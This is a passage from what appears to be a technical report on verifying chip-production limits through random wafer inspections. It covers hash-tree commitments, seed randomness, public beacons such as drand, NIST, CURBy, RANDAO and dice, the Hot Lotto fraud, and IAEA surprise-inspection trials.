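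To open a line, the operator reveals its contents, its salt and the one neighbouring code needed at each level of the tree. Anyone can then recompute the codes from that line up to the root. If the result matches the published root, the line was on the original list. No one can use the neighbouring codes to learn about other wafers as long as those wafers' salts stay secret. A list of 10,000 wafers needs 14 levels, so the proof for one wafer is 14 codes long and takes up less than half a kilobyte.

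Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a tree for talks with North Korea. The United States wants a complete declaration of nuclear sites, but North Korea fears that the declaration would serve as a target list. With a hash tree, North Korean diplomats could bring a single code on a piece of paper and disclose the sites one by one as the talks progressed. Each entry would include a random number supplied by the inspectors, to prove that North Korea had not prepared the entry before receiving the number.

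The tree has a place for each of the 151,200 points on a grid covering the country, although the researchers expected only 100 to 200 sites. The remaining places contain commitments to "nothing here". If American intelligence suspected a spot, North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there without revealing anything about anywhere else. A fab could similarly reserve one place for every serial number it might issue. No wafer could then appear on the list twice, and inspectors who came across a carrier on the fab floor could ask the operator to open the commitments for the wafers inside.

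### A miniature draw

Suppose a very small fab holds eight wafers from two lots, K7 and R3. The operator declares that K7 carries modem chips and R3 camera chips. In fact, wafers R3-11 and R3-25 carry forbidden AI processors. Inspectors will take three wafers.

1. The operator writes the eight wafers on numbered lines, builds a hash tree and publishes the root. The list itself stays secret.
2. The inspectorate, the host state and a third state each commit to a number and then reveal it. The numbers are 71, 38 and 64, which add up to 173. The last two digits, 73, are the seed.
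3. Everybody multiplies each line number by 73 and keeps the last two digits. This simple rule takes the place of a keyed hash, so that readers can check it by hand.

| Line | Wafer (secret until opened) | Declared chips (secret until opened) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K7-02 | modem | 73 |
| 2 | K7-09 | modem | 46 |
| 3 | K7-15 | modem | **19** |
| 4 | K7-21 | modem | 92 |
| 5 | R3-04 | camera | 65 |
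| 6 | R3-11 | camera | **38** |
| 7 | R3-18 | camera | **11** |
| 8 | R3-25 | camera | 84 |

4. The three lowest results belong to lines 7, 3 and 6.
5. The operator opens these lines. It also publishes the codes of lines 4, 5 and 8 and the joint code of lines 1 and 2. From these, everybody recomputes the root and finds that it matches.
6. The inspectors collect R3-18, K7-15 and R3-11. A laboratory strips a die from each and finds an AI processor on R3-11.

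The public never learns what was on the other five lines. The inspectors were a little lucky, since drawing three of these eight wafers catches at least one of the two forbidden ones 64 per cent of the time. If the operator had known the seed would be 73, it would have put the forbidden wafers on lines 4 and 8, which have the two highest results.

### How long the seed must be

A real draw would probably use a 256-bit seed, which has 2^256 possible values. But there are about 2^1,940 ways to choose 300 wafers from 10,000, so nearly all samples could never be drawn.

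By Eastlake's strict standard, a completely random choice needs as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible samples. Choosing a committee of ten from 100 people takes 44 bits. By the same standard, the wafer draw would need 1,940 bits, or about 65 drawings of the American Powerball lottery. In practice, he considers 40 bits enough for the committee, even if the pool is large, because using fewer bits barely changes each person's chance of selection or the correlation between any two people's chances. His revision recommends 42 bits.

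Cryptographers have a more general reason for accepting short seeds. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long series of numbers. Under the usual definition, given in *Indistinguishability between quantum randomness and pseudo-randomness under efficiently calculable randomness measures* (2023), the generator is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from true randomness, except with negligible success, even if the tester knows how the generator works.

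A wafer draw can itself serve as such a test. Suppose that, for some list fixed in advance, draws made from short seeds missed every forbidden wafer 6 per cent of the time instead of 4.7. Anyone could then tell the generator's output from true randomness by running the draw repeatedly and counting the misses. A secure generator rules this out, so the inspectors' chance of success must be almost exactly what it would be with 1,940 truly random bits. The argument fails if the operator can adapt the list to the seed. It also depends on the generator being secure, which cryptographers customarily assume of standard generators but have not proved.

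Some generators need no such assumption but give a weaker guarantee. *Can Random Coin Flips Speed Up a Computer?* (2010) describes one that turns 20 random bits into a million, any two of which behave as if independent. This is useful for estimating averages but rather weak for catching violations. If each wafer has a 3 per cent chance of selection and only pairs are known to be independent, the chance of missing all 100 forbidden wafers could be as high as 24 per cent.

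Very short seeds are dangerous because the operator can run every possible draw before fixing its list. If the whole seed were a four-digit lottery number, there would be only 10,000 draws to run. Some lines would come up slightly less often than others, and putting the 100 forbidden wafers on the least-used lines would raise the chance of escape from 4.7 to roughly 8 per cent. With a 40-bit seed this advantage practically disappears, and with a 256-bit seed there are too many draws for anyone to run them all.

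### Choosing an empty missile silo

The closest published design to a wafer draw concerns missile silos. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, consider a state that promises to keep at least 200 of its 300 silos empty. It wants to prove this without inspectors and without revealing where its missiles are. Every six months it would go through the following steps:

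1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret numbered list of 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each line, hashes each line separately and publishes the 200 codes.
3. At a set time on the day before the demonstration, everyone takes the number published by a beacon. The example uses one run by the University of Chile, at 19:30 on 17 June 2025.
4. A fixed calculation turns parts of this number into two line numbers, in the example 142 and 138. The state opens both lines, and anyone can check them against the published codes.
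5. The last bit of the beacon's number decides between the two silos. It is even, which selects the lower line number, 138, and therefore Silo D-96.
6. The next day the state opens the cover of Silo D-96 and leaves it open while commercial satellites take pictures.

Satellites might not be able to see the bottom of the shaft, but a state would be very unlikely to leave a nuclear missile exposed to the weather. Alternatively, the state could livestream the opening and paint a pattern beside the silo. Satellites could photograph the pattern days later to confirm the location. Patton and Podvig outline a field experiment to test these ideas, ideally with a real empty silo.

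The procedure opens two lines to deter the state from listing the same empty silo twice, but this gives little protection. Suppose the state has loaded 150 silos instead of the permitted 100, leaving only 150 empty ones for its 200 lines. If it lists loaded silos on the other 50 lines, each demonstration has a 25 per cent chance of exposing it. If it instead lists 50 of the empty silos twice, the chance that the two opened lines show the same silo is only 0.25 per cent. An operator could hide 100 missing wafers in the same way, by listing other wafers twice, so there is good reason to give each serial number a single place in a hash tree.

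The codes in the worked example are also too short for real use. Eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion codes, while the ten-digit random number on each line has 10 billion possible values. For any given code, about nine silos in ten could be paired with some ten-digit number that produces it. After the draw, a state could find such a number with an ordinary graphics card and claim that the selected line referred to an empty silo of its choice. Full-length codes would prevent this, but an outsider could then test all 300 silos with all 10 billion numbers in a few minutes and discover which silos are empty. A real list therefore needs both full-length codes and much longer random numbers.

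The timing is harder to fix. Patton and Podvig argue that one day's notice is too short to remove a missile, but they estimate that removing the warhead section takes only several hours and removing the rest takes several more. By those estimates, a missile could be removed overnight, though satellites might detect it. Wafers are much easier to move than missiles, so a day's notice would be far too long for a fab.

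The demonstration also shows only that one silo is empty on one day. The researchers reply that a state keeping 50 extra missiles would have to unload and reload them around every demonstration, which means 100 operations every six months, and that others would probably notice. A fab routinely moves thousands of wafers, so extra movements would be much harder to notice.

### A passport for each warhead

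A list of the wafers in the fab today doesn't show how each one got there. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a protocol that commits a state to the whole history of each item. Every warhead has a "passport", and its owner adds an entry whenever the warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, with details such as the time, place, operation and staff responsible. These details form the bottom level of a small hash tree, so the owner can later reveal the place, for example, without revealing the staff. Each entry also contains the root of the previous entry's tree, so changing an old entry would break the chain.

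The owner sends the other state the new root and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the entry follows the treaty's rules without revealing its contents. At agreed intervals, the other state picks some entries and asks to see particular details. If Russia learns that one entry records maintenance in Texas, it can infer that the warhead was already in Texas at the previous entry, because maintenance does not involve transport.

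The protocol also covers accidents. In one example, a Russian train carrying a warhead should arrive within 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia cannot produce the usual proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and explains the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission. A fab could report broken wafers the same way, although the treaty's drafters would still have to decide how many explanations to accept.

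Perry and Zhukov built a working prototype. Creating a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented server, and checking one took about 25 milliseconds. A fab that recorded 10,000 events a day would need some 260 servers running continuously, which a chip company could easily afford. Much of the time goes into computing two hash functions, one American and one Russian, because neither state trusts the other's. The prototype places the two resulting codes side by side, so a cheat who wanted to change an entry would have to break both functions. But if either code leaked information about the entry, secrecy would be lost. Philippe and colleagues mention more elaborate ways of combining hash functions that can protect against both tampering and leaks.

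For wafers, the main benefit of a passport is that the operator cannot invent a wafer's past after the draw has selected it. The warhead entries hide even how many warheads exist, but a wafer list would have to reveal its length because the draw depends on it. In the warhead scheme, the other state also chooses which entries to challenge, so an accused state could complain that the choice was unfair. For wafers, a public seed could determine the choice instead.

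### A true and complete list

None of these methods can prove that the original list was accurate. Thomson states that his process does not cover how people assemble the options. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, write that once states have made a declaration, the remaining challenge is to confirm that it is correct and complete.

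The draw does help inspectors check correctness. If they compare 300 randomly selected wafers with their entries and find no discrepancy, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the entries are false. This again assumes that the laboratory is reliable and that no wafers have been swapped.

A random draw cannot test whether the list is complete, so Philippe and colleagues rely on challenge inspections. If the United States finds suspicious activity at a place that North Korea cannot show it declared, inspectors go there. The risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start. In a fab, inspectors could pick a carrier from a machine or a storage rack, read the serial numbers on its wafers and ask the operator to open the matching entries. A wafer without an entry would be a violation, whatever chips it carried. But this works only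 in places inspectors can enter, and an operator with a hidden storeroom would keep its unlisted wafers there.

Perry and Zhukov accept that their system depends on accurate records and argue that states have good reason to keep them. A government that loses track of its warheads risks theft, and foreign intelligence may expose a false second set of books. A fab also needs accurate records, since its own software has to track every carrier's location. But the operator could give inspectors different records from the ones it uses. In the standard example, it could leave the forbidden wafers out of the inspectors' copy by deleting as few as four of the 400 lots.

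## How public sources of randomness have performed

Treaty parties could take some of their seeds from services that already publish random numbers for anyone to use. Election officials and lotteries have generated their own for years. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which describes a protocol for auditing confidential records, requires that each output of a public source have only one possible value, be unpredictable before a scheduled time, and be verifiable by anyone afterwards. For an inspection, the number must also be available when the inspectors need it.

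### The NIST beacon

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has run a beacon since 2013. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the beacon publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds with a sequence number, a time stamp and a signature. Each output also includes the hash of the previous one, so NIST cannot replace an old number unnoticed. NIST upgraded the beacon in 2018, but the new version is still labeled "Beta" and its specification is a draft.

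These safeguards only protect numbers that are already public. NIST, or anyone with enough access to its equipment, could read a number before its release. NIST could also generate 21 numbers in secret and publish the one that suits it, with a valid signature, or switch the beacon off. The specification allows NIST to mix in public data from outside, which would show that a number was generated recently but not that NIST generated only one.

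NIST does not appear to publish a count of the beacon's outages. In any case, a rival of the United States has little reason to accept a seed from an American agency, and the United States would have as little reason to accept one from a Chinese beacon.

### drand and the League of Entropy

The drand network spreads the work among many publishers. The League of Entropy, the coalition that runs it, has 15 independent member organisations according to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, and a Swiss association looks after it. drand's *Concepts* sets out the procedure:

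1. The members' computers, called nodes, jointly create a public key and a private key. Each node receives only a share of the private key, which never exists in one place.
2. At each scheduled time, every node uses its share to make a partial signature on an agreed text and broadcasts it.
3. Anyone with enough partial signatures can combine them into a full signature and check it against the public key.
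4. The hash of the full signature is the random number.

The threshold for a full signature must be more than half the number of nodes. Each round has only one valid signature, so once the keys exist, the members cannot change a result even if they all collude. But if enough of them collude to reach the threshold, they can compute every future number, as drand's *Security Model* states.

In December 2020 drand was expanding from 18 nodes to 22, with a threshold of 12. With 22 nodes, any 12 together could foresee the results and any 11 could stop them. Fewer organisations might be enough, because one organisation can run several nodes. The drand status page lists three nodes for the software company Protocol Labs.

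From time to time the nodes replace their shares, which stops an attacker from combining five shares stolen last year with seven stolen this year. But the private key stays the same, and twelve old shares from the same period would still reveal it, so users have to trust that former members deleted theirs.

An attacker can also learn a round's number early without controlling the threshold number of nodes. It knocks about half the nodes offline, collects partial signatures from the others and withholds its own, which lets it decide when everyone else learns the result. It cannot change that round's result, but it would get a new draw if the treaty's rule skipped a delayed round. The rule should therefore name a round and require everyone to wait for it.

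The drand network has been very reliable. Its status log showed 100.0 per cent uptime over the 90 days to 28 February 2026. *Retro on the drand testnet outage of Feb 21, 2024* (Romailler, 2024) also gives the main network's uptime as 100 per cent, but that figure must exclude July 2020, when drand deliberately took the network down and restarted it from scratch.

Romailler describes how a test network failed after losing its spare nodes one by one. Twelve nodes took part in creating the keys, with a threshold of seven. Two failed to finish, one missed an upgrade, and the operator of another accidentally overwrote its key, which left eight. An update then caused connection errors, and the network stopped for about 45 minutes.

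A more worrying fault affected the main software from June 2024 to February 2025. McClurg (2025) explains in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* that one node could issue certain commands on behalf of the others. A rogue member could have expelled the rest in stages, lowered the threshold and recovered the private key. McClurg is confident that nobody did this on any major network, because many people would have noticed at once. The developers released a fix the day after a member reported the fault. Reviewers had missed it when they checked 70,000 lines of code, and the project had not been able to fund a reward for people who find such bugs.

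Users can have trouble even when the beacon works. In September 2024 many computers on Filecoin, a data storage network, fell behind because their own software could not verify drand's numbers, according to Filecoin's *Node out of sync / partial network outage* (2024). The following month drand's users had to leave one of its networks, fastnet, because it did not comply with a technical standard, and a treaty that had named fastnet would have needed an amendment.

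States could avoid some of these problems by running the software themselves. Suppose two rival blocs each had 11 nodes and the threshold were 12. Neither bloc could compute future numbers alone, but either could halt the beacon. Either bloc could also wait for one partial signature from the other, learn the result and then refuse to complete the signature. The treaty would therefore still have to punish refusal.

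### A beacon based on quantum physics

An ordinary random number generator could contain a list of numbers that its maker prepared in advance. The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, uses a physics experiment to rule this out. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, a paper that *Nature* published in 2025, describe how it works:

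1. The university publishes the analysis it will use and requests data from NIST's laboratory in Boulder.
2. The laboratory creates pairs of entangled photons and sends the two photons of each pair to stations about 110 metres apart. Each station randomly picks one of two measurements and finishes before even a light signal could bring news of the other station's choice.
3. After a minute and about 15 million trials, NIST publishes a hash of the results and sends the results privately to the university.
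4. The university checks that the two stations' results are correlated in a way that no prepared list could reproduce.
5. It commits to using the next drand number. When that number appears, the university combines it with the results to produce 512 random bits.

NIST and the university keep separate public records that include each other's hashes, so neither can rewrite its own record unnoticed unless the other rewrites its record too.

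In CURBy's first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts to produce a random number succeeded, or 99.7 per cent. Most of the failures were software errors in the timing equipment. A number normally took between three and a half and five and a half minutes. The success rate overstates the service's availability, because the photon detectors' refrigerators need about seven hours a day to recover, and a request made during that time counts as a success if the number eventually arrives. One refrigerator fault lasted about 40 hours, and a power cut interrupted the service on 5 December 2023. The Boulder campus lost power again on 17 December 2025, and repairs were still under way four days later, according to NIST's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025). That notice concerned NIST's clocks, so it is not evidence that CURBy stopped.

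The experiment protects users from a dishonest supplier of photon equipment, but they still have to trust the laboratory's recorders. NIST could invent convincing results on a computer and know them in advance, but it could foresee the final number only with the help of enough drand members to reach the threshold. Withholding the number is much easier, since either NIST or the university can stop the process alone. Both also have the experimental results, so they can calculate the final number as soon as drand publishes, while everyone else waits for the university.

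*Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) describes a newer design that needs only one quantum device, which users do not have to trust. But the design does not guarantee a number, because the operator can always publish a failed proof.

### Ethereum, where steering pays

The records of these beacons provide little evidence of how well they would resist a determined cheat, since nobody is known to have had much to gain by cheating. Ethereum's record is more informative. Once per epoch (6.4 minutes), its randomness source, RANDAO, helps decide which participants will propose the next blocks and collect the fees. A participant's chance of selection is proportional to its stake, the money it has deposited.

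Each proposer contributes a number that it cannot choose, but it can influence the result by missing its turn. As with other last-revealer attacks, a participant with the last k turns in an epoch can choose among 2^k results. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, give the chance that a participant with a share α of the total stake holds exactly the last t turns as

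α^t × (1 − α)

A participant with 28 per cent of the stake should hold exactly the last four turns in 0.44 per cent of epochs, or about once a day.

Participants gain little by using these chances. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO*, compare two forms of cheating. A participant with 20 per cent of the stake can raise its share of turns to 20.7 per cent by skipping some of its own, and to 21.0 per cent by also pushing other participants' blocks off the chain. With 30 per cent of the stake, the figures are 31.5 and 32.8 per cent.

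Nagy and colleagues then looked for cheating in records from September 2022 to October 2024. The largest participant, Lido, held about 28 per cent of the stake and had 47,694 opportunities to influence the result by missing turns. In 12,883 cases it would have gained by missing at least one turn, but did not. It held the last four turns 737 times, almost exactly as often as the formula predicts, and missed one or more of them only three times. Neither Lido nor any other large participant won significantly more turns than expected by chance.

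This restraint is only mildly reassuring for a treaty. Lido could have gained a few extra turns at some risk to its reputation, whereas a government making forbidden chips would have far more to lose if an honest draw exposed it. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) finds that the incentive to cheat depends heavily on what the turns are worth. A participant with 35 per cent of the stake can earn about 6 per cent more by cheating if every turn is worth the same, and about 14 per cent more if five turns in a row bring a large bonus. The paper also finds that large enough fines for missed turns can make honesty more profitable than cheating, though fines that deter investors may not deter a state.

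Rigging a wafer draw is closer to attacking one valuable turn, which Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025) investigated in *Slot a la carte*. Their online summary, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, puts the chance of winning a chosen turn at 99.5 per cent for a group with 33 per cent of the stake and 65 per cent for one with 28 per cent. The smaller group would have an average of 24 results to choose from in each epoch. It would miss only about one turn on average, which is hard to distinguish from a network fault. In the standard example, choosing from 24 draws would give the operator a 68 per cent chance of finding a harmless one.

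The operator could bias RANDAO without any stake of its own by bribing just the last proposer, which would give it a second draw. Nagy and colleagues expect a market in which proposers sell their influence over the result to the highest bidder. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* rules out RANDAO because the last proposers can bias it.

### Dice in public

Colorado uses dice to choose which paper ballots to compare with the records of its counting machines. For the November 2025 election, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting to make a 20-digit seed (Colorado Secretary of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025), which software then used to choose the ballots. The seed has about 66 bits of randomness, well above the 42 that Eastlake recommends for choosing a committee.

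Colorado fixes the list of ballots before it draws the seed. According to Verified Voting, an organisation that tracks election rules, the secretary of state chooses the contests to audit by the Friday after election day. The state then draws the seed and the sample at a public meeting on the thirteenth day. Because the software produces the sample at that meeting, the counties' ballot lists must already be in it. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require counties to hash and upload these lists and the machines' vote records even when they practise. A county therefore can't rearrange its list after the dice have set the seed.

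The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) specifies that officials take the digits in the order of the rolls. The order matters because an official who threw all 20 dice at once and then arranged them could usually choose among trillions of seeds.

Nobody can predict a fair roll, but whoever supplies or throws the dice might be able to influence the result. An official could also declare an unwelcome roll invalid because a die had touched the edge of the table, so the rules should settle such cases in advance. Observers who attend in person can examine the dice, but those who watch by video have to trust that the video is accurate.

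Rival states could each throw their own dice under cups and lift the cups together, using the cups in place of cryptographic commitments. Adding the states' digits and keeping the last digit of each sum would give a fair seed even if one side's dice were loaded.

### A lottery machine with a hidden rule

An electronic generator would be more convenient than dice, but it could be rigged even after an independent laboratory certified it, as the Hot Lotto fraud in the United States shows. Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, whose random number generators were used in 37 states and territories, according to Fortune (2015). He wrote code that let him predict the winning numbers on three days of the year. The ABA Journal, citing an investigator's affidavit, reports that the code was installed on a machine after a security firm had audited the machine. The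 machine ran normally on all other days, so tests on those days would have found nothing wrong.

Between 2005 and 2011 Tipton rigged jackpots that paid out more than $2 million, according to OCCRP's *US Man Faces 25 Years in Prison for Lottery Rigging* (2017). He came under suspicion over a much larger prize, drawn in December 2010. GGB News reports that a Belize-based trust claimed it a year later, hours before the deadline, but would not say who had bought the ticket. The lottery refused to pay. In 2014 investigators released a video of the buyer, a man in a hooded jacket, and people identified him as Tipton. Investigators later recovered a generator used in Wisconsin and reproduced winning numbers with it. In 2017 Tipton admitted tampering with the machines.

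The fraud was discovered because someone had to collect the prize. A fab operator who rigged a draw would have no prize to collect, and the inspectors would test 300 permitted wafers, find no violation and have no reason to examine the machine.

### Choosing a source for a fab

| Source | Trust in one country | Usual delay | Inside a fab without a network link | Proof for absent parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
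| NIST beacon | Complete trust in the United States | Up to a minute | Someone must bring the number in | Signature proves who published it, not that it is random |
| drand | Depends on where the members are | Seconds | Someone must bring the number in | Anyone can check the number |
| CURBy | Both laboratories are American | About 4 minutes, or hours during cooling | Someone must bring the number in | Detailed public record |
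| RANDAO | Little, but large stakeholders can steer | About 6 minutes | Someone must bring the number in | Anyone can check the number, but not why a proposer missed a turn |
| Dice | Little, if each side throws its own | Minutes | Works | Witnesses' signatures and video |
| Electronic generator | Trust in everyone who has handled it | Seconds | Works | Almost none |

Dice have the best combination of properties when all the states can send a delegate, but drand offers much stronger proof to states that cannot, because they can check the number without trusting anyone's account of the dice roll.

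Fab operators may not allow inspectors to bring connected devices inside, but the inspectors could still use drand. Someone outside could read them the number and its signature over the fab's own telephone, and they could check both on a laptop that holds the public key. Since each round has a fixed time, they would also know if they had received the wrong round's number. However, the operator's staff outside would learn the number as soon as drand published it, so if it took ten minutes to reach the inspectors, the operator would have ten minutes' notice. The inspectors could avoid giving this notice by rolling dice beside the wafer carriers instead.

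### Combining sources

The parties could hash together numbers from several sources so that they don't have to rely on any one of them. The seed is random if at least one source is good and nobody can choose any of the other numbers after learning that source's number.

A one-digit seed can be made by adding a die roll to a digit from drand and keeping the last digit. If drand's digit is 9 and a cheat rolling the die already knows it, they can get a seed of 3 with a die loaded to show 4, or any other seed with a different loaded die. Drand's digit then gives no protection, even though it was perfectly random. If the cheat rolls the die before drand's digit is known, the seed is random however badly the die is loaded. Hashing the numbers instead of adding them does not solve this, because a cheat who chooses last can try different numbers until the selection is harmless to them.

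A fab's operator would first commit to the wafer list. The delegations could then roll dice at 10:00, write down and sign the result, and combine it with the drand round due at 10:01. Loaded dice would not help a cheat who could not predict drand's number. If the dice were fair, corrupt drand members could work out the seed a minute early but could not change it. The parties could also add a NIST number, but it would have to be public before the drand round; otherwise, NIST could choose it after seeing everything else. CURBy follows the same principle by committing to its experimental results before drand publishes.

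Adding sources helps less when they depend on one another. CURBy already uses data from NIST and a number from drand, so adding it to those two provides little extra protection. Each new source can also fail and hold up the inspection. If the inspectors went ahead without a missing number, anyone able to block that source could get a second draw, so waiting is safer. A delayed drand round will have the same value whenever it appears, but the inspectors would have to keep the carriers in sight until then.

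## Short-notice inspection tested in nuclear plants

A sound random seed and a fixed list of goods are of little use unless inspectors can arrive unexpectedly and find the listed goods still there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons, has tried such inspections at working factories. Its trials are the closest precedent for a wafer draw.

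### Declaring first

A nuclear fuel factory receives uranium in steel cylinders and ships fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) all year. Inspectors who come a few times a year see only what is in the building on those days. An operator could keep accurate records for the visits and falsify them for the rest of the year.

In 1984 Gordon and Sanborn proposed a remedy in *Approach to IAEA material-balance verification with intermittent inspection*, written for a uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The operator declares each item in a "mailbox" before it knows whether inspectors will come, and it cannot change the entry afterwards. It then keeps the item on site for an agreed hold time. Inspectors arrive on random dates, open the mailbox and check some of the items that should still be on site.

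Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, give three conditions for drawing conclusions about all the items from checks on a few:

1. Every item has a chance of selection.
2. The operator declares what each item contains before learning which ones the inspectors will check.
3. The operator cannot alter or swap an item between its selection and the check.

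Under these conditions, inspectors are as likely to pick an item with a false entry as one with a true entry, so the items they check over a year are a fair sample of the year's output, including items that arrived and left between visits. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, 300 checks over the year give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the same as in the standard example, as if the whole output stood in one warehouse. This works only if the false entries are spread over the year, because a short burst of cheating can fall between two visits.

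The hold time is there to meet the first condition. If inspectors never came at weekends and items could leave after a day, anything finished on a Friday evening could leave before an inspector came. The hold has to start when the item is declared, because until then the inspectors have no entry to check it against.

### Eight surprise visits to Westinghouse

In 1993 the IAEA tested the method for six months at Westinghouse's fuel factory in Columbia, South Carolina. The mailbox was a desktop computer in a sealed aluminium box. Its keyboard was locked inside, and the factory's staff could reach only a floppy disk drive. Every working day they inserted a disk listing new items, corrections, shipments, and items they had packed or fed into the process. The computer added its own date to each entry. Staff also faxed the data to the IAEA in Vienna. The mailbox received about 2,700 entries during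 the test, covering about 1,000 fuel assemblies.

Inspectors arrived unannounced eight times between March and August, and each inspection lasted two or three days:

1. The inspectors asked for the factory's own stock list, which took staff about an hour and a quarter to produce.
2. They unsealed the mailbox, copied the new entries and used a laptop to work out which items were still within their hold time.
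3. They picked several of these items at random.
4. Westinghouse employees escorted them to the storage areas, where they counted items, read tags and put temporary seals on the selected ones.
5. They measured most of the selected items with radiation detectors on the following days.

On an average visit, the mailbox showed about 160 assemblies in stock, of which about 24 were still within the hold time. The inspectors gave about three of these a gamma-ray check and about two a fuller neutron measurement.

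Fishbone and colleagues concluded that the visits and the mailbox were practical for a large fuel factory. They also recorded several difficulties, most of which would be worse in a fab.

The factory was meant to hold assemblies for seven days until June and for four days in July and August, but some left early because of production needs. About 40 per cent of the assemblies went for packing within seven days, 20 per cent within four days and 1.5 per cent after one day. Early departures only shrink the sample a little if the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator would send off early the items it wanted to hide. A wafer treaty would therefore have to treat an early departure like a missing wafer.

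Declarations also came late. Staff entered about 80 per cent of them the day after the event, and 15 per cent three days after because nobody made entries at weekends. About ten assemblies went for packing on the day of their declaration, which left almost no time to check them.

The inspectors needed about three hours after arriving to identify the assemblies they would check, and on some visits they put this off until the second day. The delay did little harm because a fuel assembly is several metres long and moves by crane, but a person can carry 25 wafers out of a room in a minute.

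Finally, the mailbox, the factory's list and the actual stock did not always match. Items were moving during the inspection, some were out of reach, and both the data and the inspectors' software had faults. The inspectors had to check the original documents and ask staff for explanations. In a fab, temporarily halting all carrier movements would make such a count easier.

The trial provides good evidence that a busy factory can accommodate surprise inspections, but almost no evidence about whether they would catch cheating. Westinghouse was a willing partner, and Fishbone and colleagues do not report that anyone planted false entries to test whether the inspectors would find them. They also do not describe any way for Westinghouse to confirm that the inspectors' choice was random.

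### A faster mailbox at Portsmouth

The IAEA used a mailbox again at Portsmouth, an older enrichment plant that was diluting highly enriched uranium from the American nuclear stockpile. *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson and Gordon, 2000) describes five short-notice inspections between December 1997 and July 1998.

The items here were cylinders that emptied into the plant within days. The agreed hold times ran from 18 to 186 hours, depending on a cylinder's size and contents, so staff had to declare each connection and disconnection as soon as they could, day and night. Inspectors could come at any time, including weekends and holidays. They were meant to reach the cylinders within about an hour during the working day and three hours at other times. Two cameras covered the nine places where cylinders could be connected, and scales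 under the cylinders recorded their weights. If an operator had removed a cylinder while the inspectors were at the gate, the removal would have shown up in both the camera footage and the weight records.

The IAEA concluded with high confidence that the plant had diluted 3.7 tonnes of uranium. The system was cheap, at an estimated $65,000 to adapt the mailbox. But the shift supervisors who typed the entries made many errors. All of these could be explained from the plant's logs, except those for one cylinder.

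A fab's software already tracks its carriers, which should prevent most typing errors. But an operator who saw inspectors at the gate could still change the entry for a forbidden lot and call it a correction. The list therefore has to close when the inspectors arrive, and any later change should count as a discrepancy.

The Portsmouth data were classified, so the plant could not fax them to Vienna, and the inspectors had to rely on a sealed box on the operator's premises. A hash tree would avoid this problem because the operator could send the inspectorate a new root every hour without revealing any entries.

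### Trading visits against hold time

In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (2006), Boyer, Gordon and Jo calculated how many inspection visits a centrifuge enrichment plant would need. Such plants spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA aims for a 50 per cent chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of an amount containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

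Their first formula comes from Gordon and Sanborn. With simpler letters, it is

P = g × (v × f / 365) × ⌊(h + (c − 1) × f + d) / f + 1⌋

- P is the chance of detecting a falsified cylinder.
- g is the chance that the inspectors select that cylinder if it is on site during a visit.
- v is the number of visits a year.
- f is the number of days needed to fill or empty a cylinder.
- h is the hold time in days.
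- c is the number of cylinders the operator must falsify to divert 75 kilograms.
- d is the length of an inspection in days.
- The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

Suppose one falsified cylinder is enough and takes four days to fill. Inspectors make 14 visits of three days each, the hold time is 14 days, and g is 65 per cent. The expression in brackets is (14 + 0 + 3)/4 + 1 = 5.25, which rounds down to 5. Each visit covers a window of 5 × 4 = 20 days, so 14 visits cover 280 days of the year, or 77 per cent. Multiplying that share by g gives a 50 per cent chance of detection.

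Boyer and colleagues examined four combinations of visits and hold times, each designed to reach about 50 per cent:

| Visits a year | Hold time (days) | Length of each inspection (days) | Visits × hold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 | 192 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 | 200 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 | 196 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 | 198 |

The last column hardly changes, so halving the hold time takes roughly twice as many visits. Boyer and colleagues thought operators would not accept a 32-day hold and the IAEA would not want 18 visits, and they favoured 10 to 14. The scheme in use at the time had 12 scheduled visits and a hold time of about 30 days.

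The formula somewhat overstates the chance for visits on truly random dates. It adds up the 20-day windows as if they never overlapped. To avoid overlap, inspectors would have to space out their visits, which would make the visits easier to predict. If the 14 dates are chosen independently, some windows overlap and the chance in the example falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Getting back to 50 per cent takes about 19 visits.

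The second formula, by Nishimura, concentrates on the number of items checked. If the measurements recognise every falsified cylinder, it becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p × n / m)^(m × k)

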